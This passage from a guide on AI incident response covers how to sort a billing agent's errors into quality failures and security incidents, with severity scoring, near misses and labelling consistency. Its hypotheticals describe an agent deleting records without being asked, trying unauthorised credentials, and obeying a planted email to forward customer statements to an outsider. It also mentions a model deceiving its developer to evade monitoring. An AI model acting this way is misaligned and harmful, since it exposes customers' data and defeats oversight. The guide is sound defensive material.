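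Rerunning a request can easily miss a rare error. Suppose the agent picks the wrong recipient in 1.2% of its emails. An engineer who reruns a request 50 times has a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.988 to the power of 50 is about 0.55. The engineer would need about 250 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. These figures hold only if every run is equally likely to fail, which may not be true. If the agent confuses only customers who share a surname, the engineer could see the error often when testing with two such customers and never with anyone else.

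A rerun is still useful for finding conditions that make an error more likely. It should use a copy of the system with the live tools disconnected. Otherwise, the agent may send the same statement to the same stranger again.

### Ruling out an attacker

The company can take the precautions in step 5 without believing that there is an attacker. A mistake is usually the likelier explanation for a misdirected statement, but keeping the agent away from outside emailloses the company only a few hours if there was no attacker. Without that precaution, the agent may read the planted email again tonight if there was one.

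To exclude an attacker, an investigator can search everything the agent read in that session for instructions, the stranger's address and the false figure. The investigator should also check whether anybody used the agent's credential from an unexpected place, and whether the errors fit an innocent pattern such as shared surnames. These checks can't prove that there was no attacker, because an attacker can word an instruction to look like ordinary business, so "excluded" can only mean that a reasonable search found nothing.

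The search also has to take little staff time, or the team won't be able to keep up. A company with a hundred wrong figures a day could have software check all of them against the text the agent had read, and have a person look at a sample.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) lists "adversarial attack or malfunction" among the factors to assess before anyone declares an incident. Assessing this first risks a delay that the effect view avoids, because the answer may take days. The AI Safety Institute explains that a company that has recorded only a system's inputs and outputs may be unable to tell a hallucination from contaminated data or a faulty outside service.

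### Severity and the way back

The label determines who investigates, and they use the severity to decide how fast to act. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as its effect on data and on the system's function, and uses the highest score as the overall severity. In its example, an incident that scores 4 for data and no more than 2 for anything else is critical. Using the highest score instead of an average keeps low scores from hiding a serious leak. However, it can understate many small harms, because any number of harms scored 2 still gives an overall score of 2.

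The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, would count the data a model could have reached as well as the data it did reach. That is sensible in the first hours, when nobody knows which data the agent accessed. Once the logs show that it forwarded three statements, the company should tell its customers about those three and treat the agent's access to everyone else's statements as a vulnerability to fix.

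A quality failure can be severe too. OWASP describes how Air Canada's chatbot made up a policy on bereavement fares and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. This is the closest real example to the invented balance in case 1. No customer data leaked and no record changed, so a security team would have had little to do. The airline still needed lawyers, a correction and a search for other passengers who had been told the same thing.

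Lawyers should decide on notification from the facts, whatever severity score the team has chosen, because some legal deadlines may already be running.

Everything else goes to the quality team, but a ticket should return to the security team if the error recurs after a fix, if the false output turns up in a stored record, or if someone finds that an outsider could trigger the error on purpose. Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each repair, because a system whose output varies can pass one test and still be faulty. If the error occurs in only 1.2% of statements, 50 correct statements in a row are weak evidence that the repair worked.

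### Near misses

Suppose a mail filter stops a statement addressed to the wrong customer. Nobody has received it, so the answer to every question in step 3 is no.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether an event must cause harm to count. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged "near harm", while the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" both require actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some events that only raise the risk of a catastrophe, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect their own near misses.

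A company should keep the same evidence for a near miss as for an incident, but skip the full response. It should also count its near misses each month. If the filter stopped 12 statements last month and 40 this month, the address lookup is getting worse, and the company can repair it before a customer is harmed.

Blocked attacks still belong with the security team. If the filter stopped the email because an outsider had asked for the statement, the outsider can try again. Cases where an agent tries a credential nobody gave it also belong with the security team, even if the server rejects the credential.

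### A night of 1,000 statements

Suppose the billing agent sends 1,000 statements overnight. Of these, 950 are correct and 30 contain invented balances. Another 12 are real statements that go to the wrong customers. Five more contain invented balances that the agent also saves in the ledger. The agent forwards the last three, which are real statements, to an outsider because an email contained instructions to do so. It also deletes 200 payment records by mistake, and an engineer restores them after four hours.

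In the morning, the company's finance staff see only that payments are missing, and the first complaints are about a wrong balance or a stranger's statement. The company disables the agent's tools for sending, writing and deleting, copies the logs and the mailbox, and begins sorting the cases into these groups.

To find misdirected statements, an investigator compares each recipient with the address on the customer's account. This finds 15 statements, the 12 mistakes and the three that went to the outsider. The investigator can distinguish the two groups only by checking the text the agent had read.

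The wrong balances are harder to find. Comparing the emails with the ledger reveals 30 of them but misses the other five, because the ledger contains the same invented figures. To find them all, the investigator has to recalculate every balance from the original charges and the bank's record of payments.

The order of events also affects the classification. If the agent deleted the payment records before it wrote the statements, a wrong balance could be a correct calculation from damaged records. In that case, the company should handle the error as a consequence of the deletion. Here the logs show that the agent never looked up the accounts behind the 35 wrong figures, so it made those figures up.

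| Group | Effect view | Attacker view | Authority view | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 correct statements | No failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| 30 invented balances, emailed only | Quality failure | Quality failure | Quality failure | Quality failure |
| 12 real statements to the wrong customers | Security incident | Quality failure | Security incident under company policy | Security incident |
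| 5 invented balances, also saved in the ledger | Security incident | Quality failure | Disputed, because the agent had permission to write balances | Security incident |
| 3 statements forwarded to an outsider | Security incident | Security incident | Security incident | Security incident |
| 200 payment records deleted | Security incident | Quality failure | Security incident, if nobody asked for the deletion | Security incident |

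Here the procedure gives the same labels as the effect view, and 20 of the 50 faulty statements go to the security team, along with the deletion. On the attacker view, the team would get three statements. The procedure and the effect view would disagree if the outsider had also used the email to dictate some of the 30 false balances. Under the procedure, those balances would then be part of a security incident even though the ledger was intact.

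Because of that possibility, the planted email makes the agent's other errors that night suspect. The investigator has to find out whether the email's text was also in the model's context when the agent deleted the payments or chose the 12 wrong addresses. If the session identifiers show that the agent read the email at 4 a.m., after everything else had happened, the company can treat the other errors as mistakes.

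The company should open four incidents rather than 21, one each for misdirected statements, false ledger entries, forwarded statements and deleted records. Each incident should list the customers affected, and the company should merge any that turn out to share a cause. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, but grouping by cause is the most practical answer.

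The forwarded statements probably deserve the highest severity, because the recipient went looking for them. The deletion could be more severe if the company had sent payment reminders during the four hours. The company would have to document all four incidents under the GDPR, and lawyers would decide which ones require a notice. The 30 customers with invented balances also need a correction the same day, since some may be about to pay.

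### Who declares the incident

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, an AI engineer does the work of declaring an incident, the incident commander has the final say, and lawyers and communications staff only have to be told. An engineer who knows the agent can spot odd behaviour early, but may also be inclined to treat something as a bug when a customer would consider it a leak. The lawyers should probably have a say too, because the declaration may affect when a deadline starts.

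It is safer to let anyone open a case and have the commander decide its label. Customer service staff are likely to hear about a misdirected statement before any engineer does. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Microsoft argues that unnecessary escalation does little harm and late escalation can do a lot. That holds for a single case, but when an agent produces a hundred errors a day, they need to be filtered before they reach the commander. The questions in step 3 could be used for this.

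Companies may also be unsure which team owns an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to settle in advance whether the security operations centre, the application's developers or the AI platform team owns an AI incident. Brennen's list of topics for an AI incident policy includes who makes decisions, how to triage, how to reproduce and verify an incident, and how to keep a chain of custody. OWASP suggests that a company with fewer than 200 employees form a response group of five to seven people, with a security analyst doubling as the AI specialist.

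The guides differ more on speed. OWASP's sample targets for a critical incident allow 15 minutes to start containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, spends the next 24 hours looking for related cases, and accepts that a lasting fix takes longer. If finding the cause can take weeks, as Brennen thinks, OWASP's four-hour target for removing it is unrealistic for many agent errors. The 15-minute containment target is achievable if the company has already decided which tools to switch off.

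A company that rents its agent may also be unable to find out why the agent went wrong. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical planning agent that reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the company that used the agent never learns the cause. A contract that gives the customer access to the logs would help. The institute observes that an AI incident often first appears as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so a register of agents would also help. An analyst who finds a strange credential in a database log could use it to look up which agent uses the credential and who runs that agent.

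Turri (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposes something similar on a national scale in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*. A database of AI systems, set up before anything goes wrong, would be linked to a mandatory repository of first-hand, validated incident reports under federal oversight. An anonymous channel would let engineers describe failures without fear of reprisal. These reports would depend less on what companies and journalists choose to publish.

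### How reliably people and models sort incidents

No published study has measured how consistently people separate quality failures from security incidents. The closest large test used different labels. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models label 6,639 incidents from public databases. Each model assigned an incident to one of 20 risk categories, such as prompt injection or misinformation, or marked it as out of scope.

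The results varied by category. When the models' combined label was prompt injection, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which many AI systems use to search documents. Lambros and Wilson attribute the difference to how clearly each category's definition separates it from similar ones. For example, the models often confused the exposure of hidden instructions with prompt injection, because attackers commonly do both.

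More than a third of the incidents (2,394) were out of scope because they involved harms such as biased hiring. Such cases are hard for a model to recognise. On a test set labelled by a person, one model identified only 49% of the incidents that belonged in no category. A company that used a similar model to sort its agent's errors could send many ordinary bugs to the security team.

The human labels are uncertain too. One reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The reviewer's initial label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final decision differed in only 553 cases (46%). So in roughly 350 cases, the reviewer switched to the models' label after seeing it. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether seeing the votes helped the reviewer notice something they had missed or whether they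 deferred to the models.

The models did worst on the data most relevant to agents. They reproduced only 26% of the labels that another OWASP group had separately given to 46 incidents involving agents.

The models in the study are old now, and current ones would probably do better. Twenty overlapping categories are also harder to apply than three questions about what happened to some data, particularly for a company that has its own logs rather than a short public description. Even so, the study is a reason to be wary of the AI Safety Institute's proposal for an AI "Incident Judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and choose how to contain it. A model could reasonably suggest a label, but only after an analyst has written one down.

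Companies can make disagreements over classification matter less by recording the answer to each question as well as the final label. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incident databases can use several classification schemes at once, because classifying by cause provides different information from classifying by harm. If the billing company records the effect on data, the permission the agent exceeded and any sign of an attacker as separate fields, it can work out the label under any of the three views, including one that a regulator adopts later. The reporting template they propose also records whether dates and numbers are known, estimated or unknown, which is useful early in an investigation.

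A company can test its own consistency by having two analysts label the same errors separately. The percentage of matching labels will overstate their consistency, because most errors are quality failures and many labels would match by chance. Suppose both analysts label the same 100 errors, each calls ten of them security incidents, and 88 of their labels match. They agree on four of the 16 errors that at least one of them called a security incident. By chance alone, about 82 labels would match (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.
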